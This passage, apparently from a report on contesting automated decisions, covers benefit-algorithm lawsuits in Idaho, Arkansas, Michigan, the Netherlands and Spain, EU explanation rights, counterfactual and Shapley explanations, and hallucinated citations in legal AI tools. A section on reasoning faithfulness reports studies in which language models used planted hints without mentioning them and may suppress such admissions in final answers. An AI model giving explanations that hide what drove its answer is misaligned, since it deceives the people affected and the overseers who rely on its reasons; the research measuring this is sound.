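### The assessment manual

The booklet contained the participant's answers to the SIB-R, an assessment whose scores went into the budget formula. Assessors rated dozens of everyday abilities, then copied the scores by hand from about 17 pages onto worksheets and added them up. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but couldn't copy them, and the state wouldn't let them use the booklet at an appeal hearing. Its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared for its sales and thought that people might learn the "right" answers. Winmill decided that the risk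 of error outweighed these concerns and that a protective order could deal with most of them.

The parties settled later that year, and the department promised a new budget tool. It chose one based on another assessment, the SIS-A, in which the assessor and participant discuss 49 kinds of support and try to agree on a rating for each. The state planned to give participants every rating, the scoring key and the method for converting ratings into money, but not the assessors' manual.

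That omission mattered for the same reason the definition of a missed hearing matters in the Public Safety Assessment. The manual tells an assessor what to consider before rating an item such as "interacting with community members". A participant who doesn't know this can check the addition but can't show that the assessor chose the wrong number. In *Memorandum Decision and Order (Dkt. 577)* (2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the US District Court for the District of Idaho agreed that the assessment would remain a "black box" and refused to let the state withhold the manual from everyone throughout an appeal.

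The plaintiffs requested the manual only for participants whose budgets had fallen, who asked for it, and who had signed an acknowledgment of the copyright. As an alternative, they suggested that independent assessors with access to the manual could help participants. The publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, would not let participants have the manual under any circumstances, even though it was selling copies on its website without requiring proof of qualifications.

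The ruling survived a challenge in March 2024, but the publisher would no longer work with Idaho, so the state had to start again. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline and made it pay a year of the plaintiffs' costs for monitoring its progress. He mainly blamed a decision to postpone the launch without asking him, and he called the choice of the SIS-A reasonable. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three tools, but apparently nobody had asked whether participants could see the manual. An agency could avoid repeating this problem by asking every bidder that question before it signs a contract.

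A court-appointed special master, Ruby Moore, has been helping the two sides choose a replacement model. In January 2026 the state was still looking for one and described itself as "back to square one" in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). In *About the KW Lawsuit*, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare promises participants the highest budget they have had since July 2011 until a new model is ready.

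But the delay contributed to Idaho lawmakers' decision in 2026 to cut $21.8 million from payments to companies that help disabled people live at home. Some argued that earlier increases had been meant for services and a budget tool that never arrived, the Idaho Capital Sun reported in *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Even participants with generous budgets can struggle to find anyone to provide their care.

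### Errors in Arkansas and Michigan

Arkansas also used a formula for home care, and a lawsuit there exposed mistakes in the software itself. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of help each person on a Medicaid programme needed. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups according to their assessments and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

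Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued in 2017 with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. The litigation revealed that the software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems caused by diabetes. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Assessors made mistakes too. One recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the person had no foot. Rerunning the algorithm wouldn't reveal that kind of error, but the person assessed would spot it immediately.

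The courts ruled on the narrower ground that the state's public notice of the new system hadn't mentioned that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the state, and in May 2018 a trial judge barred it from using the algorithm until it had followed the proper procedure. A state could satisfy such a ruling by publishing a better notice and keeping the same bad formula, but proper notice at least gives outsiders a chance to test a formula before anyone loses care. Arkansas changed methods in 2019 and now bases hours of care on the minutes that each task, such as bathing or dressing, should take, which is much easier for a recipient to check.

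Michigan made far more errors. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced a program called MiDAS to detect fraud, and for almost two years the agency let it decide many cases with no human involvement. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when they didn't match, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. Anyone who didn't reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment.

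Some of the mismatches came from the program's arithmetic. It could spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks, loses her job, and claims $300 a week for the remaining eight. Averaging gives her $500 of pay every week, including the eight weeks she earned nothing. The agency would then demand the $2,400 in benefits back and add a penalty of $9,600. She could disprove the accusation in minutes with her payslips if the notice showed the weekly earnings the program had assumed.

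After a federal lawsuit and pressure from federal officials, the state re-examined its old cases. Of the 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself, 93 percent were wrong. In another group of cases, where staff had played some part, 44 percent of the findings were wrong. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have received too much money, because fraud also requires intent. But the state was checking its own work and had an incentive to find fewer mistakes, so the figures are hard to dismiss.

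An official could have discovered this without source code by reviewing 20 automated findings by hand in the first month. At an error rate of 93 percent, about 19 of them would probably have been wrong. MiDAS contributed to false accusations against about 40,000 people. A 2017 settlement ended the fully automated findings. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action, after the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights.

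### SyRI, a system the court couldn't check

Dutch judges had to rule on a fraud-detection system without learning how it worked. System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined government data to pick out people for investigation. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. A coalition of civil rights groups sued in 2018.

The state wouldn't disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. It told the District Court of The Hague that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but the court couldn't verify this without the model. The authorities didn't have to notify the people SyRI flagged, and those who found out couldn't check why they had been flagged.

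In February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law had too few safeguards for such a broad use of personal data, partly because outsiders couldn't verify how the system worked. It also saw a risk of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. The government didn't appeal.

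This ruling went further than the Houston one in one respect. A Houston teacher could lose their job over a low score. A flag from SyRI led only to an investigation, but the Hague court still thought the effect on a person's private life was significant enough to need checks. It didn't have to settle how far the separate European right to an explanation applied to SyRI. As in Houston, the ruling ended the system without showing whether it had been accurate.

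### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Spain's Supreme Court instead ruled in favor of disclosing the source code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount on their bills. Civio (2025), a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, first asked for the code in 2018.

The rules for the discount are in a published decree, so in principle a rejected customer can work out the correct answer without seeing any software. The government's lawyer made a similar point in court, arguing that BOSCO is just a tool and that a judge can still decide whether a refusal was lawful. This argument is reasonable for a customer with the patience to appeal but weaker for everyone else, because if the programmer has misread the decree, BOSCO will repeat the mistake for every customer in the same position, and most of them will assume that the computer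 is right.

In February 2019 Spain's transparency council told the government to release BOSCO's technical specification and test results, but not its code. From those documents, the foundation concluded that BOSCO was rejecting some people who qualified, including certain widowed pensioners. The foundation went to court to get the code and lost twice, according to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025).

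The lower courts accepted two main objections. They held that copyright protects the government's software as it would a private company's. They also thought that publishing the code would help attackers find unfixed flaws. BOSCO is connected to tax and social security databases and handles information about disabilities and about victims of domestic violence. The evidence for this danger came from an official at the industry ministry whose unit runs BOSCO. He warned that attackers might steal or alter data, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

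The danger is real, but the security of a program that protects such sensitive records shouldn't depend on keeping its code secret. The foundation also offered a narrower option at the Supreme Court hearing in July 2025. If the judges wouldn't release all the code, they could release only the part that makes the decision, so that outsiders could compare it with the decree. That part should be of little use to someone trying to break into the databases.

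On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the foundation and ordered the government to provide the source code. It weighed the competing interests and treated access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard for algorithmic transparency* summarises the ruling as rejecting national security and intellectual property as automatic grounds for secrecy. A Spanish agency can presumably still raise either objection, but it will have to show what harm disclosure would do in that case.

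At the end of 2025, the foundation reported that the government still hadn't handed over the code, despite the ruling.

| Case | What people demanded | What they received | How long it took | What came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Houston | The method and data behind teachers' scores | General descriptions and lists of their students; more code for their expert | 3 years from lawsuit to ruling | Nobody could reproduce a score |
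| Idaho's formula | The reasons for lower care budgets | The formula, software and data | Weeks for the first order; 4 years to the main ruling | Bad data, and too little money for an estimated 10–15% of participants |
| Idaho's manual | The assessors' instructions | A copy for the plaintiffs' lawyers, none for participants | Nearly 2 years from request to ruling | Participants couldn't challenge an assessor's ratings without it |
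| Arkansas | The reasons for fewer hours of care | Details of the algorithm during the lawsuit | Over a year from lawsuit to final ruling | Errors affecting people with diabetes and cerebral palsy |
| Michigan | An end to automatic fraud findings, and refunds | A state review of past cases | About 2 years from lawsuit to settlement | 93% of fully automated findings were wrong |
| SyRI | The risk model and indicators | Neither, even for the court | About 2 years from lawsuit to ruling | Nothing about its accuracy |
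| BOSCO | The source code, specification and test results | The specification and test results, but no code by the end of 2025 | Months for the order to release documents; 7 years for the ruling on the code | Refusals of some customers who qualified |

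## Explaining an automated decision to the person affected

European data protection law offers people an explanation they can understand. This may help them more than source code, which a customer rejected by BOSCO, Spain's electricity discount program, would still need someone to read. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets organisations use software alone to make significant decisions only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person consents. They must then give anyone who asks "meaningful information about the logic involved". Police and prosecutors handling criminal cases come under a separate directive, and the two leading judgments are about credit.

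### When a score counts as a decision

The first case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. The lender had received a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

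If SCHUFA was right, OQ couldn't get an explanation from anyone. The agency wouldn't owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts. In OQ's case, the CJEU (2023) held that the GDPR's restriction applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing the score was itself the decision, because the score played a determining role in what the bank did.

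The ruling closes the gap, but much now depends on how lenders use the score. If a bank really does treat it as one consideration among several, the score would probably fall outside the ruling. Wisconsin's court similarly tolerated COMPAS because the judge had other grounds for the decision. An organisation could therefore try to avoid the duty by having an employee approve every result. The best evidence against such an organisation would be figures on how often its staff depart from the score, like those that undermined Houston's claim about its teachers.

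### What the explanation must contain

In the second case, a woman called CK wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company challenged the order, lost in October 2019 and then gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she already had enough information.

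What she had was a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and a score that showed very good credit. The explanation contradicted the refusal. A Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

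The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The list would have put her in roughly the same position as a defendant who has the Public Safety Assessment's published tables.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and in plain language, because its main purpose is to let them give their view of the decision and contest it. A company can't meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process, and it can't refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated. For a credit score, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person scored how far a change in their data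 would have led to a different result.

There is some evidence that giving people a formula can make their judgement worse. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on explanations of credit decisions, in which people given more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average.

A short explanation is hard to verify. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false information if nobody could check it. The words "actually applied" make a false explanation unlawful but no easier to detect. CK noticed a problem only because she was refused despite a good score. A made-up explanation of a bad score would have looked convincing. She can check her own data under a separate part of the same law, but checking the explanation mostly falls to regulators, who can demand any information they need from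 a company. It would be better if people could get the formula as well as the plain explanation when they wanted it, and nothing in the judgment stops a company from supplying both.

The court was stricter about trade secrets. A company that objects to disclosure must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow this. CK is therefore in a better position than Loomis, whose judges upheld the use of a formula they hadn't seen. Data Protection Report notes that regulators may lack the expertise to understand what they receive. It also isn't clear what a company must supply if its own developers can't fully explain how the system reaches a result.

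The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human makes the final decision. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes Article 86 of the Act as an explicit guarantee of clear and meaningful explanations for decisions that involve high-risk AI systems and have significant consequences. The high-risk category includes many systems for courts and police. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A European defendant in Loomis's position could probably use Article 86 to ask how much the score mattered.

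The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may not know how the score was produced, the same problem as in OQ's case. The Act partly deals with this by requiring developers to supply instructions that help users interpret the output. But these instructions will describe the system in general, and a defendant wants to know about one result. According to Data Protection Report, the first question that a national court referred to the CJEU about the Act concerned this kind of explanation.

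### Two ways to explain one score

What the CJEU suggested for CK is a counterfactual explanation. It identifies a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest one, that would have altered the result. The main alternative is feature attribution, which works out each input's share of the score. An invented lender shows how they differ. It approves anyone with at least 50 points, using this formula:

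> score = 22 + (monthly income in hundreds of euros) + 3 × (years at current address) − 10 × (payments missed in the past two years)

Marta earns €2,400 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 22 + 24 + 6 − 10 = 42, so the lender turns her down. She is 8 points short, and any one of these changes would have been enough:

- €800 more income a month, for a score of 50;
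- three more years at her address, for a score of 51;
- no missed payment, for a score of 52.

No calculation can determine which of these is smallest until someone decides how many euros equal a year at the same address. The missed payment is probably the most useful one for Marta. If she missed it 22 months ago, she can apply again in a couple of months, when it will no longer count.

Feature attribution requires comparing Marta with another applicant. The table compares her first with a typical applicant and then with one the lender narrowly approved.

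| | Marta | Typical applicant | Effect on Marta's score | Narrowly approved applicant | Effect on Marta's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €3,000 | −6 | €2,200 | +2 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | −12 | 3 | −3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Score** | **42** | **70** | **−28** | **53** | **−11** |

Marta lost the most points for her short time at her address when she was compared with the typical applicant. Compared with the narrowly approved applicant, she lost the most for the missed payment and gained points for her income. Both calculations are correct, but she can't tell from either column what would have got her the loan. For example, she lost 6 points for her income compared with the typical applicant, but with a typical income she would still have scored only 48.

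A score is harder to divide among its inputs when they interact. Suppose the lender took another 6 points off anyone who had both a missed payment and less than three years at their address. Neither input alone causes that deduction. A common solution is the Shapley value, from game theory. To calculate it, one starts with the typical applicant, switches the inputs to Marta's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. The extra deduction always appears when the second of the two inputs changes. Each comes second in half the orders, so each gets 3 of the 6 points. This convention is reasonable, but others would split the points differently.

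This gives the lender a lot of choice about which explanation to give. Awarding points for years at an address puts refugees and renters at a disadvantage, and the lender might prefer not to draw attention to that. It could truthfully tell Marta that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, and never mention her address. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the lender to list every change that would have been enough on its own. That is easy with three inputs, but with hundreds the list might be too long to read, and somebody would again have to choose which changes to mention.

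### True reasons that don't help

An explanation can also be accurate without showing the person how to get a different decision. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested explanations that language models write when a system of fixed rules turns someone down. In one test case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, either of which disqualifies it. The explanation from Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small model, said that the family had too many assets and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

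The same omission would undermine an appeal, because the family could prove that the agency was wrong about the family's assets and still lose. The explanation fails the CJEU's suggested test, since no change in the assets alone would have led to a different result.

Arunkumar V worked through every combination of facts in seven rule systems, some for US benefits and some for computer access. In six of them, when several reasons for refusal applied, naming one correct reason almost never gave the person a way to succeed. This analysis counts every combination equally, so it doesn't show how often real applicants have this problem. Across 20 models and 141,750 explanations, checking whether the stated reasons were correct identified the explanations that would fail about as well as guessing did. A strong model could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

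The most capable models did much better than the small ones. They gave the applicant a possible way to overcome the refusal in 92 to 99 percent of the refusals with several reasons, but six of the nine strongest set-ups fell below 80 percent when there were four or more independent reasons. Arunkumar V recommends building the explanation from the rules themselves, which seems sensible for an agency with fixed rules. Ordinary software can list every reason that applied, and a language model can then put the list into plain words.

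### Testing a language model's own reasons

When a language model makes the decision itself, the reasons can't be calculated from a separate set of rules, because there isn't one. The model can write a justification, but this is more generated text and may not match what produced the answer.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful explanation. An incomplete explanation omits a factor that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites a factor that didn't. In the paper's example, a model chooses between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man who is intelligent and compassionate and a 26-year-old woman who likes helping people and is good at solving problems. The model favours the woman by 74 percent to 26. If her age or sex influenced that result, an explanation that mentioned only her problem-solving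 would be incomplete, and the man would not know that he had grounds to complain.

Researchers can't see directly which factors influenced an answer, so they often plant one:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor chose it.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the change.
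4. They check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

The reasoning in the last step is usually the chain of thought, the working that many models write before their final answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested models on multiple-choice questions with planted hints. It reported that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning was on average longer than faithful reasoning, so extra detail doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Anthropic acknowledged that the test was artificial and that a model might have to write down its real reasoning on harder tasks.

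Those models are now old, and later results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent of cases and the best in 89.9 percent. A model's size mattered less than its family and how its developers had trained it.

Another of Young's figures matters more to someone contesting a decision. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the admission, but final answers may omit it simply because they are shorter. Either way, an agency that sends people only the final answer would be sending the less informative part. Agencies may not have the full reasoning to send, because several companies show users only a summary of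 it.

Measured faithfulness rates depend on the classification method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same reasoning and got rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. A law that required a model to be "90 percent faithful" would mean very little unless it also specified the test.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A model performs a huge number of operations, so any explanation a few paragraphs long has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a good reason not to call such explanations lies. But omissions still matter in law, because the omitted factor may be the one that makes the decision illegal, as the rejected nurse's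 sex could be.

Another, more practical standard is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do in a different case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of themselves help people make such predictions. Its experiments suggest that when these explanations fail, the cause is mostly difficulty putting the relevant considerations into words, and less an attempt to hide social bias.

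*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same standard without relying on the model's own account. The researchers had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in other models, propose a cause and test it by editing the prompt. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent replaced the names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the misleading names had caused most of the errors. Each investigation cost a dollar or two. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped an AI agent predict the effect of an edit better than reading the transcript did.

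An agency that uses a language model could change one fact in a person's file, run the original and changed versions 30 times each, and report whether the result changed. This is very close to what the CJEU suggested for CK. The person would get evidence about what caused the result, instead of the model's explanation of it. The test covers only the facts that someone thinks to change, so the agency should let the person affected propose some.

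Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied a similar test to legal reasoning. In their main tests, they gave models the facts of a case and asked whether those facts breached a particular right, or whether the case belonged to a particular area of law. Then they kept the facts and substituted an unrelated right or area. In their hypothetical example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without permission. That looks like a breach of the right to private life but not of the ban on torture, so a model that uses the law it cites should give different verdicts for the two.

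The seven models named the right legal authority in 67 to 100 percent of their answers. But in cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, swapping the authority changed the verdict only 30 to 77 percent of the time. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because the same facts can breach two rights or neither. The main comparisons used only 30 cases for each model and pair of authorities, and even the largest model was far from the most capable available. Still, a reader who sees the correct article in a model's draft shouldn't assume that it determined the conclusion.

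### Whether judges do any better

A defender of language models could reply that nobody applies these tests to judges. Legal scholars have long suspected that judges decide first and find their reasons afterwards. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in a 1929 article that he waited for a hunch and then worked out how to justify it. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, but may have been sincerely mistaken. If human reasons are often rationalisations, it seems inconsistent to reject software because its reasons might be too.

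A judge's published reasons are usually considered useful even if they don't describe the judge's actual thinking. A losing party can challenge them on appeal. In John Walls's case, the Kansas appeals court could reject the judge's reading of state law without asking what had motivated the refusal to show Walls his assessment. Published reasons may also bind or influence other courts in later cases. Pennsylvania's ruling on TrueAllele influenced later cases, and because its reasoning was public, the New Jersey judges could check the studies behind it.

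This answer is persuasive for questions of law but weaker for sentencing and parole, where judges and boards have wide discretion, appeals courts tend to defer to them, and a few stock phrases about the seriousness of the offence may be enough to justify a decision. Risk scores are used mostly in decisions of this kind.

A language model isn't bound by the reasons it gives, and it may give a different one for the next person, or for the same person on a second run. An agency could fix this by adopting the stated reason as its own rule, so that people in later cases could hold the agency to it. An advantage of software over a judge is that someone can run the case again without the suspect factor, whereas the judge who sentenced Loomis could not sentence him again without remembering the score.

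## Checking and repeating the answers of language models

Running a case again with one fact changed is only informative if running it again unchanged gives the same result, and language models don't guarantee this. A court or law firm that uses one therefore needs to check both whether an answer is right and whether the system would give it again. A lawyer mostly needs a law library for the first check, while an auditor needs the exact prompt and the same version of the system for the second.

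A system can pass either check and fail the other. It might cite the same invented case every time it is run, or write two well-argued memos that reach different conclusions about who should win on the same facts.

### How legal research tools work and fail

A chatbot that answers from its training alone produces a citation the way it produces any other text, by choosing words that are likely to come next. Case citations follow a rigid format of party names, volume, page and year, so a model can easily produce one that looks right but refers to a case that doesn't exist.

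Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The tool turns the lawyer's question into a search.
2. It picks out the passages in a legal database that match best, usually by similarity of wording or meaning.
3. It gives those passages to a language model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and links it to the passages.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares answering from retrieved documents to taking an open-book exam. But the search can fetch the wrong passage, and the model can misread the right one. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case. The search had probably picked that case because the plaintiff's surname was Luther and the short court order repeatedly used the word "judge".

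A tool with a database can still make things up. Westlaw's research tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. This is the easiest kind of error to catch, because anyone who looks for the paragraph won't find it.

It takes more work to catch a real case that the tool has misdescribed than an invented one. Westlaw's tool, for example, stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. This mistake is easy to make because judicial opinions set out the losing side's arguments and the lower court's reasoning before rejecting them, so a passage from the middle of an opinion may state a view that the court later rejects.

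Reliance on overruled authority is even harder to catch. LexisNexis's tool presented the rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A search by similarity will tend to find *Lopez* because the court had to discuss the old rule to abandon it. A lawyer who only confirmed that *Lopez* exists would have missed the problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that a cited authority must not only exist but also support the claim in the right jurisdiction and on the right date.

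### The 2024 test of commercial tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, made similar promises. To test these claims, Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and publicly registered the list before running it, so that they couldn't drop questions afterwards. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise.

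The researchers typed the questions into each tool and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. They graded it as incomplete if the tool declined to reply or gave no source for its main points. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85 percent.

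| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The last tool, also from Thomson Reuters, got nearly half of its complete answers wrong, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. The two have similar error rates only when incomplete answers are included in the total. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no database to search.

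These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers chose some questions to probe known weaknesses and failed even a long answer for a single false statement. Westlaw's tool had more chances to fail because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for LexisNexis's. But the tools also did badly on the general research questions, the kind lawyers buy them to answer.

The figures are also old. LexisNexis released a second generation of its product soon after the researchers finished testing the first, and the researchers said their results might not apply to the new version. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the first results came out.

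### Newer tests

In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI compared AI tools with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* lists the tools as ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four scored higher than the lawyers, although *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that they struggled with questions that covered several jurisdictions. The 2024 test did not include a comparison with lawyers. To judge an error rate of 17 percent, a law firm choosing between a tool and a junior lawyer also needs to know how often the junior lawyer is wrong.

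The Vals benchmark has no results for Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, the two companies that dominate the market. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that neither opted in, and that a third company, vLex, joined but withdrew before publication. A benchmark that vendors can leave will probably make the industry look better than it is.

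*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports the largest test of invented citations in 2026, which covered chatbots instead of research tools. The researchers gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. About 25 percent of those from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake, meaning that the case didn't exist or the citation belonged to a case with another name. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

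If a brief has 20 citations and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is fake is about 22 percent at the lower rate and 74 percent at the higher one. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so its rate is a poor guide to the best current models. But the rise shows that a lawyer can't assume each new default model will be more accurate than the last.

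Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed by lawyers before 2022, and added some false case summaries written by models. GPT-5, with search tools, caught 84 percent of the errors. It was good at spotting cases that didn't exist but caught only 53 percent of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to find outside paid databases. Its overall score implies that more than half of the errors it reported were counted as false alarms, though a few of these may have been real, since it also found mistakes that the original lawyers had made. A checker like this is useful for deciding which citations to check first, but a person still has to read the cases.

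Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested AI models on whole briefs. According to Hicks's (2026) summary of the results in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains that omissions are harder to catch than false statements because nothing on the page points to a missing case or argument. The only way to find one is to do the research again.

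The other side's lawyers will do part of that research, because it helps them to point out a missing precedent that hurts the client. But they have no reason to mention a dropped argument that would have won the client's case, so only the client's own lawyer can be expected to catch it.

### Invented citations and sanctions

Courts first paid wide attention to the problem in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Since then, the researcher Damien Charlotin has collected 2,334 cases worldwide that involve hallucinated material, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. A separate British list by the barrister Matthew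 Lee reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

Charlotin counts court decisions that deal with hallucinated content, plus a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. The count therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but ignored. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

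Liu and colleagues found that the number of such filings was growing steadily, but the newest figures show a decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The growth in AI use supports his view. In a sample of 1,600 federal complaints that Williams cites, a detector flagged AI-written text in about 1 percent in 2023 and 18 percent in 2026. If use is rising that fast while cases fall, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing must have dropped considerably.

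A fall in citations to invented cases doesn't mean that lawyers are misdescribing fewer real ones. Lawyers who switch from a chatbot to a tool with a database will cite fewer cases that don't exist, and a clerk who confirms that every case is real may stop there. Errors of the *Lopez* kind would then rarely be counted.

### What lawyers have to certify

Courts base the sanctions mainly on old rules. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This duty applies whether a mistake came from a chatbot or an associate. Some courts have added rules about AI. Magesh and colleagues found that by May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit its use.

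New York's newer rule focuses on verification. The state's courts adopted it in March 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. It permits AI and offers a model rule for individual judges to adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who files a document, with or without a lawyer, must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, review the document carefully, and independently make sure that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that they have done so. The duties Williams describes don't include handing over the prompts.

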